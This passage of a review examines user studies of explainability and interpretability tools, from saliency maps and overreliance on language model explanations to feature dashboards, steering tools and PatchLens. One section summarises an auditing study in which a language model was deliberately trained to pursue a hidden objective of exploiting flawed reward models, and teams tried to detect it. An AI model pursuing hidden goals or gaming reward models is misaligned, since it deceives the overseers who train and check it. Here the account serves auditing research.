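The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research papers. They looked for "XAI", or for a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. They then kept only the papers that also had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253 papers, which they read. Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the other 237 had tested an explanation method with people:

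128 / 18,254 ≈ 0.7%

Nobody read the 18,001 papers that the second filter removed. The filter doesn't include the phrase "user study", so a paper whose abstract mentions one could still be counted as untested. The filter would also remove two of the experiments described below, including one with 3,800 participants, because neither "human" nor "user" comes before any of the listed words in their abstracts.

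Müller (*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, 2024) searched full texts as well as abstracts and found 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps for images. A total of 128 across all kinds of explanation is therefore almost certainly too low, and the 0.7% is best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues accept that their criteria were imprecise, but note that even ten times as many tests would raise the share to only 7%. They also acknowledge that some of the 18,254 papers use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need a user study.

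*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. According to its answers, about 11% of the papers, or roughly 66, claim to conduct a user study with real people to evaluate the benefits of interpretability. This figure includes every paper that makes the claim, whatever the quality of its study. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 22, but those 25 were spread over all the questions, so the check gives little evidence of the model's accuracy on this one.

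Moshkovitz and colleagues also report rates of 19% and 20% for two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language processing. They say they analysed 79 and 108 papers from these conferences, but the percentages fit 5 out of 26 and 11 out of 56. Both rates are rough because they come from so few papers, but they agree with an earlier review of 300 papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, in which about one paper in five included a user test of its method. A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a fifth of explainability papers at major conferences include a user study of some kind.

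Some of these studies are weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

### Five kinds of evaluation

Papers use the word "evaluation" for very different activities:

| Evaluation | What happens | What it can establish |
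|---|---|---|
| Usage scenario | The designers work through an example themselves | The display can reveal something to people who know it well |
| Expert interview | Likely users describe their work or try the display | What they need and what confuses them |
| Satisfaction rating | People rate their trust, understanding or enjoyment | Whether they like the display |
| Proxy task | People answer a simplified question, such as what the model will predict | Whether the display conveys information to people who have to study it |
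| Real task with a known answer | People do the job the display is meant for, and researchers score the results | Whether the display improves the work |

The examples Yan and colleagues gave for their map of sparse autoencoder features are a usage scenario. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) includes a study similar to an expert interview. In an online survey, nine experienced users of reasoning models looked for errors in a flawed reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They then described their strategies and difficulties. Eight of the nine said they read such traces sometimes or often. Answers like these help researchers decide what to build, but can't show whether the finished tool works.

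Slack, Friedler and colleagues gave 1,000 people proxy tasks in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). Participants had to work out what a model would predict for a given input, and how the prediction would change if the input changed slightly. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations in the calculation increased.

Whether a task is a proxy depends on what the display is for. Predicting an AI's output is only a proxy for a doctor's real work of making a correct diagnosis, but it is much closer to the actual work of someone checking a model before release. Müller makes this argument for including prediction tasks in a review of saliency maps, and it applies even more strongly to interpretability research.

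### Why ratings and proxy tasks can mislead

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave different groups of people a proxy task or a real task, using the same simulated AI. The AI classified photographs of meals by whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. Its explanations either showed four photographs of meals the AI had matched as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognized. Each person saw 24 meals, half with each kind of explanation.

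In the proxy task, 183 people saw the meal's true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI with similar meals more | 58% | 35% |
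| Preferred the AI with similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Accuracy with similar meals when the AI was wrong | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with ingredient lists when the AI was wrong | 41% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the proxy task would have concluded that people prefer explanations that show similar meals, and that both kinds of explanation work equally well. In the real task, people preferred ingredient lists but were much better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. A designer who relied on ratings from the real task would therefore have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching mistakes.

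Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's decision had to study the explanation, and most said the ingredient lists took more thought. People judging the meals could ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation.

When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, a standard way of testing interfaces, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention than they normally would. A researcher who watches experts think aloud while using a dashboard could therefore overestimate how carefully they would read it alone.

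Explanations improved accuracy in the real task, from 68% with recommendations alone to 74%. People without AI scored 46%. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have done about as well as people who read the explanations. The statistical test also seems to have treated each person's 24 answers as independent, which makes the improvement look more certain than it is. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which each person sees four correct and four incorrect answers, so someone who accepts every answer scores only 50%.

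### Where saliency maps help

Müller reviewed 68 studies that measured how saliency maps affected people's performance on tasks involving images. Of the 47 that compared the maps with no explanation, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm, and 70% found no effect on at least one measure or condition. These figures add up to more than 100% because a study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They also count small and large benefits equally. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of people's performance.

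The task explains more of the variation than the method used to make the map:

| Task | Effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a model relies on an artefact or other bias | Usually helpful, with important exceptions |
| Learning how a model tells two similar kinds of leaf apart | Helpful |
| Learning to classify unfamiliar images, with maps as feedback | Helpful |
| Understanding why a model confuses two similar kinds of fox | Not helpful |
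| Classifying everyday objects with an AI's help | Little convincing evidence of benefit |
| Classifying medical or sonar images as an expert | Usually not helpful |

In both the leaf and fox tasks, which came from the same researchers, people had to predict the model's answer. The maps probably helped with the leaves because the model used a particular part of the leaf, which a map can show. With the foxes, the maps for the two species looked almost identical. A saliency map shows which parts of an image the model used, but not how the model used them. Estimating age from a photograph raises a similar difficulty, because people already know to look at the face but find it hard to turn wrinkles into a number.

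The maps' usefulness also depended on whether the AI was right, in opposite ways for different tasks. Maps mostly helped people understand the AI when it was wrong, because the highlights could reveal that it had relied on the wrong part of the image. They mostly helped people classify the image when the AI was right, because the highlights drew attention to the right part. In one study, maps led medical experts to diagnose disease in images that showed none. Users who don't already know whether the AI is right can't tell whether a map is likely to help them.

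### Finding out what a model relies on

Noticing a model's bias is the use closest to interpretability research, and the evidence is less encouraging than the table suggests. One experiment in Müller's review was published with TCAV, a method that measures how much a model's prediction depends on a concept. Users define the concept with example images, for instance of stripes.

The researchers trained image classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The captions always named the object for one classifier and were random words for another. The researchers then tested each classifier on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied more on the picture or the caption. Fifty people on Mechanical Turk looked at saliency maps for one of the two classifiers. For each class of object and each of two types of map, they saw four images with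 their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the classifier.

The maps correctly conveyed which of the two was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other type conveyed the wrong one, so a user would have needed to know in advance which to believe. The experiment can't show whether people got wrong answers because the maps misrepresented the classifier or because people misread the maps.

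Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder problem of whether an explanation can reveal a spurious cue that an engineer doesn't already know about. A spurious cue predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, a model that estimates age from hand X-rays might learn to recognize a hospital's tag if the tag appears mainly on X-rays of young children.

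They asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on spurious cues. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Only some of them knew there might be spurious cues. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad saliency maps, TCAV scores, or the training images that most influenced the prediction. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

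| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected a faulty model only when they had TCAV scores and knew what kind of problem to look for. Müller counts the same experiment as evidence that saliency maps help, because people with maps rated the faulty model lower than the sound one, while people with neither explanations nor a warning rated the two equally.

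The maps made people more doubtful about the faulty model, but a median rating of 3 isn't enough for a safety check because it leaves the decision open. Influential training images also lowered ratings of the faulty model, but people rated the sound model just as low, so these tests need a sound model for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations without human readers. When the images did not contain the spurious cue, most saliency maps gave little sign that the model was flawed. When a tag was present, the maps often highlighted it even if the model did not rely on it, so a careful reader could reject a sound model. The researchers advise using saliency maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, by choosing images that contain the cue and explaining the prediction associated with it. Invisible changes, such as a blurred background, were hard to detect with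 these methods even when the researchers knew about them.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Its evidence is a score computed for each explanation method, which can show that the explanations contain useful information but not that a person would notice it.

### Believing explanations of wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, each with 50 people, of four visual explanation methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with similar patches from training images. In one set of studies, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The images showed either birds, which most people can't identify by species, or everyday objects. The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that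 people had to rely on the explanations.

| Explanation and images | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet, birds | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66% | 63% |
| Grad-CAM, objects | 71% | 55% |
| BagNet, objects | 66% | 64% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The gap between the columns is more informative because it shows whether the explanation helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The gap was only 5 percentage points for Grad-CAM on birds.

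Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but participants had no earlier belief about which species a bird was, so they may simply tend to say yes. The study had no group without explanations, because those participants would have had no basis for answering. It therefore can't show how much the explanations increased belief.

A second task reduced the effect of people's tendency to agree. They saw four predictions for one image, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM on birds, the explanations helped most when the model was right and people could have simply trusted it. People chose correctly 71% of the time in those cases but only 26% of the time when the model was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

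BagNet allowed an unusually direct test of whether people can read a heatmap. It adds up the values in each class's heatmap and predicts the class with the highest total. To find its prediction, people only had to choose the one of four heatmaps with the most red and least blue. They succeeded for 50% of the birds that the model classified correctly and 30% of those it got wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps looked too similar. A bar showing each heatmap's total would probably have made the task easy.

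The participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but lowered the rating to 3.5 once they saw their scores. A satisfaction survey that ended before people learned their scores would have missed this drop.

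*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE presented the prototype methods unfairly. HIVE hid their activation values and split the prototypes by class, which isn't how many of these models reach a decision. People might do better with the full explanations, but Kim and colleagues simplified them because pilot participants found ProtoTree's decision process overwhelming. The objection doesn't affect the heatmap results.

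### When seeing more makes mistakes harder to catch

A model simple enough to show in full might avoid these problems, because the display can't misrepresent it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and added the results.

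The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw the weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the rounded predictions were the same for all but one of them, so differences between the groups came from the presentation. For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g is a person's guess of that prediction, and p is the person's own estimate, then

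simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − p|

A low simulation error means the person can predict what the model will do. A low deviation means they followed the model's advice, which is desirable only when the advice is good.

People who saw a two-feature model with its weights displayed made the smallest errors when guessing what the model would predict, as the researchers expected. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights, although following the model would have improved their own estimates.

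The final apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the bathrooms contributed more than $1 million and the prediction was much too high. People who could see the weights had the information they needed to find the mistake, but they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see them. An experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average had the same result.

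Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Estimating first may have made them notice the unusual apartment, though this compares results from separate experiments.

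These findings matter for interpretability interfaces because people failed by not looking at the right thing, even though the display was accurate and they had shown they could use it to predict the model. The first two experiments also suggest that showing a lot of detail adds to the problem. People who saw all eight weights had the highest average errors, both in predicting the model and in estimating ordinary prices, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

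*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) found that professional data scientists tended to trust two common interpretability tools too much. One tool draws models in which each input makes a separate contribution to the prediction, and the other displays SHAP importance scores. After six pilot interviews, the researchers watched 11 data scientists use the tools to look for common problems in data and models, then surveyed 197 more. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the study as evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstand and misuse.

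Observation and surveys can't show whether people would have done better without the tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. Those with interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A clear chart can lead readers to accept an answer before they have checked it.

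Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 76% said the methods had helped moderately or significantly, but 44% said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. Only four of the 34 had run a user study. The methods may well have helped many of them, but their reports are hard to interpret because people who can't check an explanation can't easily judge its value.

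### Explanations of language models' answers

Most of these experiments used image classifiers or simple models for tabular data. Language model studies from 2025 and 2026 mainly test written explanations and reasoning traces. Their results mostly match the older finding that an explanation can make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check.

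*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed chains of reasoning. People who agreed with the model's conclusion and trusted it more were less likely to notice errors in the reasoning. This is a correlation, so trust may have made people less careful, or they may have trusted the model because they missed the error. Either way, their trust was weak evidence that the reasoning was sound.

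*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several other studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more, whether or not it was right. It also reports that measures to make people think harder reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. If people reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, they have become more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. So making people commit to an estimate first, which looked promising in the apartment experiments, may not be enough.

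The paper distinguishes between explanations that help people predict a model's behaviour and explanations that help them judge whether a particular answer is correct. The apartment experiments show that an explanation can help with one of these tasks without helping with the other, so testing it on one is weak evidence about the other. Someone studying how a model works may need help predicting its behaviour, while someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs help judging whether it is correct.

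*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking study in which people saw a claim, the model's verdict and its level of certainty, and could click to open two passages of evidence. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. People mainly used the evidence. 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants also called the explanations useful, especially when the model was correct or highly certain, but they found neither type significantly more useful than the other.

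## Do tools for inspecting a network's internals help their users?

The experiments on explanations mostly tested saliency maps, simple models or written reasons for an answer. Researchers have asked people to use displays of features, layers or circuits much less often. In some of those studies, they measured whether people could predict what a part of a network responds to. In others, they watched experts use a tool or tested whether beginners learned anything from one.

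### Predicting which images activate a neuron

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments on whether people can recognize what a single neuron or learned feature in an image classifier responds to. They adapted their task from Borowski and colleagues (2021), who used it to compare two ways of illustrating a neuron. One uses photographs that strongly activate the neuron, and the other uses feature visualizations, which are synthetic images made by adjusting pixels until the neuron is highly active.

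In the 2021 task, people saw images that strongly activate a neuron beside images that barely activate it, then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 82% of the time when the example images were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Photographs may have helped more because the new images were also photographs.

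Zimmermann and colleagues, whose work Colin and colleagues summarize, later asked people to predict how changing an image, such as by covering part of it, would affect a neuron. Synthetic images could improve the predictions but had little advantage over photographs. Designers therefore have little reason to replace real examples with synthetic ones, though showing both might still help.

### Neurons compared with learned features

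Colin and colleagues used the same task to test whether people recognize learned features more easily than neurons. They got the features from non-negative matrix factorization, not from a sparse autoencoder. This method approximates a table of activations A as

A ≈ Z Dᵀ

Each row of A holds the activations for one input, each column of D is a feature's direction, and Z holds each feature's strength on each input. Z and D can't contain negative numbers, so features can only add to one another. As with a sparse autoencoder, only a few features tend to be strong on any one input.

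The researchers started with 80 neurons from each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten features from its layer's activations on those images. They kept the feature that was most often the strongest. Each participant judged 40 units, either all neurons or all learned features. Nine images that strongly activated the unit were on the right of the screen, nine contrasting images were on the left, and the two candidates were in the middle.

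People can sometimes answer the original task correctly without knowing exactly what the neuron responds to. If the strongly activating images and one candidate show fish, while the contrasting images and the other candidate show dogs, people can match the fish without knowing whether the neuron responds to scales, fins or water. Colin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with contrasting images from the same or related categories. They analysed answers from 392 of the 481 people they recruited.

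| Classifier and contrasting images | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. They are also larger than they look, because guessing gives a score of 50%. If people either recognize a pattern or guess at random, a score of 85.1% means they recognized it in about 70% of trials (2 × 0.851 − 1), and a score of 76.2% means they did so in about 52%.

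The type of unit also affected which classifier looked more interpretable. With neurons, people's performance did not differ significantly between the two classifiers, but with learned features they did better on ResNet50. An interface that shows only neurons could therefore make a network look more confusing than it is.

The advantage of learned features obtained this way is fairly convincing. But each feature came from images that already activated a particular neuron, whereas the dictionaries in current tools come from a layer's activations on all kinds of data. Unlike the BERT study, the experiments also didn't compare the features with random directions, so a high score doesn't prove that the network uses the pattern. Colin and colleagues did, however, check that changes in the learned features would affect the classifiers' outputs at least as much as changes in the neurons. They concede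 that matching the categories only partly removed the shortcut.

The evidence for text is thinner. Colin and colleagues point out that when Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features, one team member rated all 162 neurons and features.

Choosing between two images is also easier than saying where a feature is active. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) showed people visualizations and importance maps for sparse autoencoder features from several image models, and asked them to predict where each feature would activate in a new image. People could interpret features from models trained on labelled images more easily than features from self-supervised models, which learn without labels, or from large general-purpose models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx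 and colleagues (2026) combine this location task with a test of whether people can name what a feature represents.

Naming is closer to what the reader of a feature dashboard does. But these experiments by Colin's group compared units or models, not ways of displaying them, so they help researchers decide which features are worth showing but not how to draw them.

### Experts searching for a concept

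*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for finding sparse autoencoder features that match a concept. The user types the concept, chooses a layer, and looks for matching features on a two-dimensional map. They can then test a feature by entering their own text or strengthening the feature and reading what the model writes.

One of its charts helps users notice bad feature descriptions. It ranks passages of text by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely their meaning matches the feature's automatic description, then plots one rank against the other. If the description is good, the passages lie near a diagonal. A passage far from the diagonal suggests that the description is too narrow or too broad. In one demonstration, a user investigated such a passage for a feature described as referring to plants. The passage used "plant" to mean a factory, which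 suggested that the feature responds partly to the word itself.

Li and colleagues tested the tool with 12 computer science students who had taken part in language model research. After training, the students spent 20 minutes finding the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their choice. They then rated ten statements about the tool, with averages from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. All 12 students said they would use it again.

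The ratings show that the students liked the tool. Li and colleagues don't report how many of them found a suitable feature or how long they took. One student said the tool helped them find the most relevant layer quickly, but nobody used another tool for comparison, so the study can't show whether a plain search box would have been slower. Researchers could easily test the diagonal chart by giving people features with deliberately wrong descriptions and counting how many they catch with and without the chart.

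### Teams searching for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues set a more realistic task in a 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team trained a language model to do whatever it predicted reward models would rate highly, even when it had learned that the ratings were flawed. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it.

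The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and its training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies. Between them, the teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose bad behaviour.

This is good evidence that skilled people with enough access can uncover a hidden objective, but poor evidence about displays. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and either might have been enough. The teams also had different members and chose their own methods, and nobody compared teams with the same access but different interfaces.

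Even the apparent benefit of access could be a coincidence. If one of the four teams was going to fail for a reason unrelated to access, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team with the least access.

To measure the value of a display, researchers would need many similar teams with the same access, only some of which could use the display. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model with the same kind of hidden objective (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025), so researchers outside Anthropic could run such a test. *AuditBench* (2026) already compares tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. However, an AI agent does the investigating, so the results don't show whether a person would read the same output correctly.

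### Changing a feature to test an explanation

Steering means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs, to see how the output changes. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers while they used a steering tool, SemanticLens, to investigate mistakes made by CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

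SemanticLens lists the sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to a prediction, with example images and a short description of each. A slider sets a number m between −1 and 1, which changes a feature's activation from a to

a′ = a(1 + m)

A setting of −1 turns the feature off, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 makes it twice as active. If suppressing a feature corrects the prediction, the user has evidence that the feature helped cause the mistake.

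In one task, words printed on an image misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. All eight participants corrected both kinds of mistake, but one fixed the printed-word error on the fourth attempt without recognizing the problem or finding the feature responsible. Fixing a prediction is therefore weak evidence that someone understands why it was wrong.

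Labarta and colleagues found that only one participant understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another thought it retrained the model. The researchers recommend explaining the slider with tooltips or animations. Participants valued the example images most, but half found the written descriptions confusing.

Seven people turned suspicious features down, while only two turned helpful ones up. Labarta and colleagues suspect that the interface encouraged this because it ranked features by how much they contributed to the wrong prediction. If so, the order of the list influenced which experiments people thought to run. Researchers could test this by showing the same features in a different order.

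After using the sliders, six participants said they trusted the explanations because they had seen the model respond. But everyone saw the explanations without sliders first, so part of the change could come from practice. Participants also needed fewer attempts on the gender task than on the other task (1.5 on average, compared with 2.1), but the gender task always came last and most of them found it easier. Since everyone succeeded at both tasks, the study can't show whether steering works better than another method. The printed words were also visible in the image, so people could have guessed the cause without the tool.

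Three participants pointed out that fixing one image doesn't show that the change will work on others. One suggested displaying a score for the effect on the whole model, so that users could weigh a local improvement against damage elsewhere.

Labarta and colleagues also describe a larger study, by Diallo and colleagues (2025), in which 190 people rated the emotions in text from steered language models. People noticed the intended emotions more when the steering was stronger, but beyond a certain strength the text became less coherent. The study shows that people can perceive the effects of steering, but it doesn't show that steering helps them understand a model.

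### Explaining circuits to students

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a web application that presents three kinds of analysis. A heatmap shows how much each input token influenced each output token. A three-dimensional scatterplot places the user's prompt among prompts for different kinds of task, such as translation. The third display is a circuit graph, a kind of attribution graph. A second AI model writes an explanation beside each display.

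Eighteen computer science undergraduates used all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Those new to language models got 95% right on average, those with intermediate experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and suggest that the application reduced barriers for beginners.

Easy questions would produce the same pattern. With nine questions, an average of 95% means beginners missed less than half a question each, so more experience could hardly have raised their scores. In a group of 18, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, and the observed one was 0.30. Nobody answered the questions without the application or without the written explanations. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context, which may have raised their scores.

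The students rated the heatmap lowest for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5, and gave the scatterplot a median of 5 for clarity. In interviews, some seemed overwhelmed by the full circuit graph. These ratings could help a designer decide what to simplify, but the displays showed different information, so the ratings don't reflect display design alone. The scatterplot may also mislead students who find it clear because, like a flat feature map, it can place prompts close together that aren't especially similar. The ratings don't measure whether students realized this.

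### A display of a chatbot's personality

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, a set of instructions that shapes how it behaves. Software measured how far the prompt moved the model's activations in directions associated with traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. It turned these measurements into scores for 16 traits, arranged in eight opposing pairs.

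Forty-two people saw the scores in a sunburst chart, a ring with a wedge extending outward for each trait. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could chat with their bot for ten minutes and revise the prompt.

The designers wanted the jagged outline of the chart to give an immediate impression of the chatbot's personality. They avoided bars in a list because people pay more attention to items at the top. However, wedges get wider as they get longer, so their areas exaggerate differences between scores. If the wedges start 2 centimetres from the centre, one that extends 2 centimetres has 2.4 times the area of one that extends 1 centimetre:

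(4² − 2²) / (3² − 2²) = 12 / 5 = 2.4

The wedges also point in different directions, so readers can't compare their ends along one straight scale. Hovering over a wedge shows its exact percentage, which reduces the problem for readers who do so. Karny and colleagues didn't test whether people read the sunburst more or less accurately than bars.

People who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but it had no detectable effect on how they designed their chatbots. They wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar trait scores. The chart also did not make people significantly more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

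Karny and colleagues found that people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits they could analyse. For instance, people expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the scores indicated. But participants made these predictions before anyone saw the chart, and nobody repeated them afterwards, so the study can't show whether the chart made people's predictions more accurate. Some of the mismatch may also come from inaccuracy in the scores. In tests on prompts written to express each trait to different degrees, the intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for the best-measured traits, but only 34% for hallucination.

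The evidence that the chart increased trust is weak, although the paper reports a significant increase. After the chat, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). This was the only one of ten survey comparisons with a p-value below 0.05. The group that saw the chart had also started with slightly higher trust, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). More trust would not necessarily be an improvement, since people who saw the chart were no better at avoiding unwanted traits.

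### Replacing a heatmap with words people can move

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students who had no background in machine learning research. The students used the logit lens in a programming notebook that displayed the results as heatmaps. Ten of the 13 described themselves as "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heatmaps. They also had trouble connecting the rows and columns with what happens inside the model, and several asked for a more direct view of how each token changes from layer to layer.

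This is a useful warning for designers who treat heatmaps as self-explanatory. But the students rated their own familiarity, and Lincroft and colleagues did not test how accurately the students read the colours. Much of the difficulty came from not understanding what the axes meant, which a better colour scale would not fix.

The researchers then built PatchLens, a browser tool that prints the model's top word in each cell of a grid and draws arrows to show how information moves between layers. Users can also do activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into the model's processing of another. For example, a user can drag a cell from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" onto the matching layer for "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activation contained enough information to change it, though the model may also store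 that information elsewhere.

In the main study, 32 people without an AI background used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. They then answered 13 questions about how these models produce text. PatchLens users got 7.44 right on average and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66, a difference of −1.22 questions (95% confidence interval: −2.78 to 0.34).

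The result is inconclusive, but it rules out a large advantage for PatchLens on this test. The test may have disadvantaged PatchLens users, since one question depended on the term "weights", which their tutorial didn't use. Without that question, the difference shrank to −0.91. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI from the start.

The groups differed much more in what they tried. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Many adapted questions from the tutorial. One tutorial question, which began "Earlier I told you my favorite color", was meant to show that the model knows only what is in the prompt. A participant rewrote it to ask about a favourite pet.

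The extra prompts people wrote with PatchLens can't be attributed to the grid alone, because its tutorial contained 18 example prompts and suggested that people try their own, while Transformer Explainer opened with a sentence already loaded. Writing prompts is a sign of active exploration, but in this study it did not come with higher test scores.

PatchLens users reported slightly less mental effort than the other group, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. They complained less about jargon but more about operating the interface. Difficulty understanding what parts of the display meant was mentioned by 38% of them, compared with 24% of the other group. They could read the words printed in each cell, but they still had to learn how to read the grid.

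### What a study of 61 people can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two groups of 32 and 29 people and the usual 5% significance threshold, the smallest difference that gives this power is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/32 + 1/29) ≈ 0.72

standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target.

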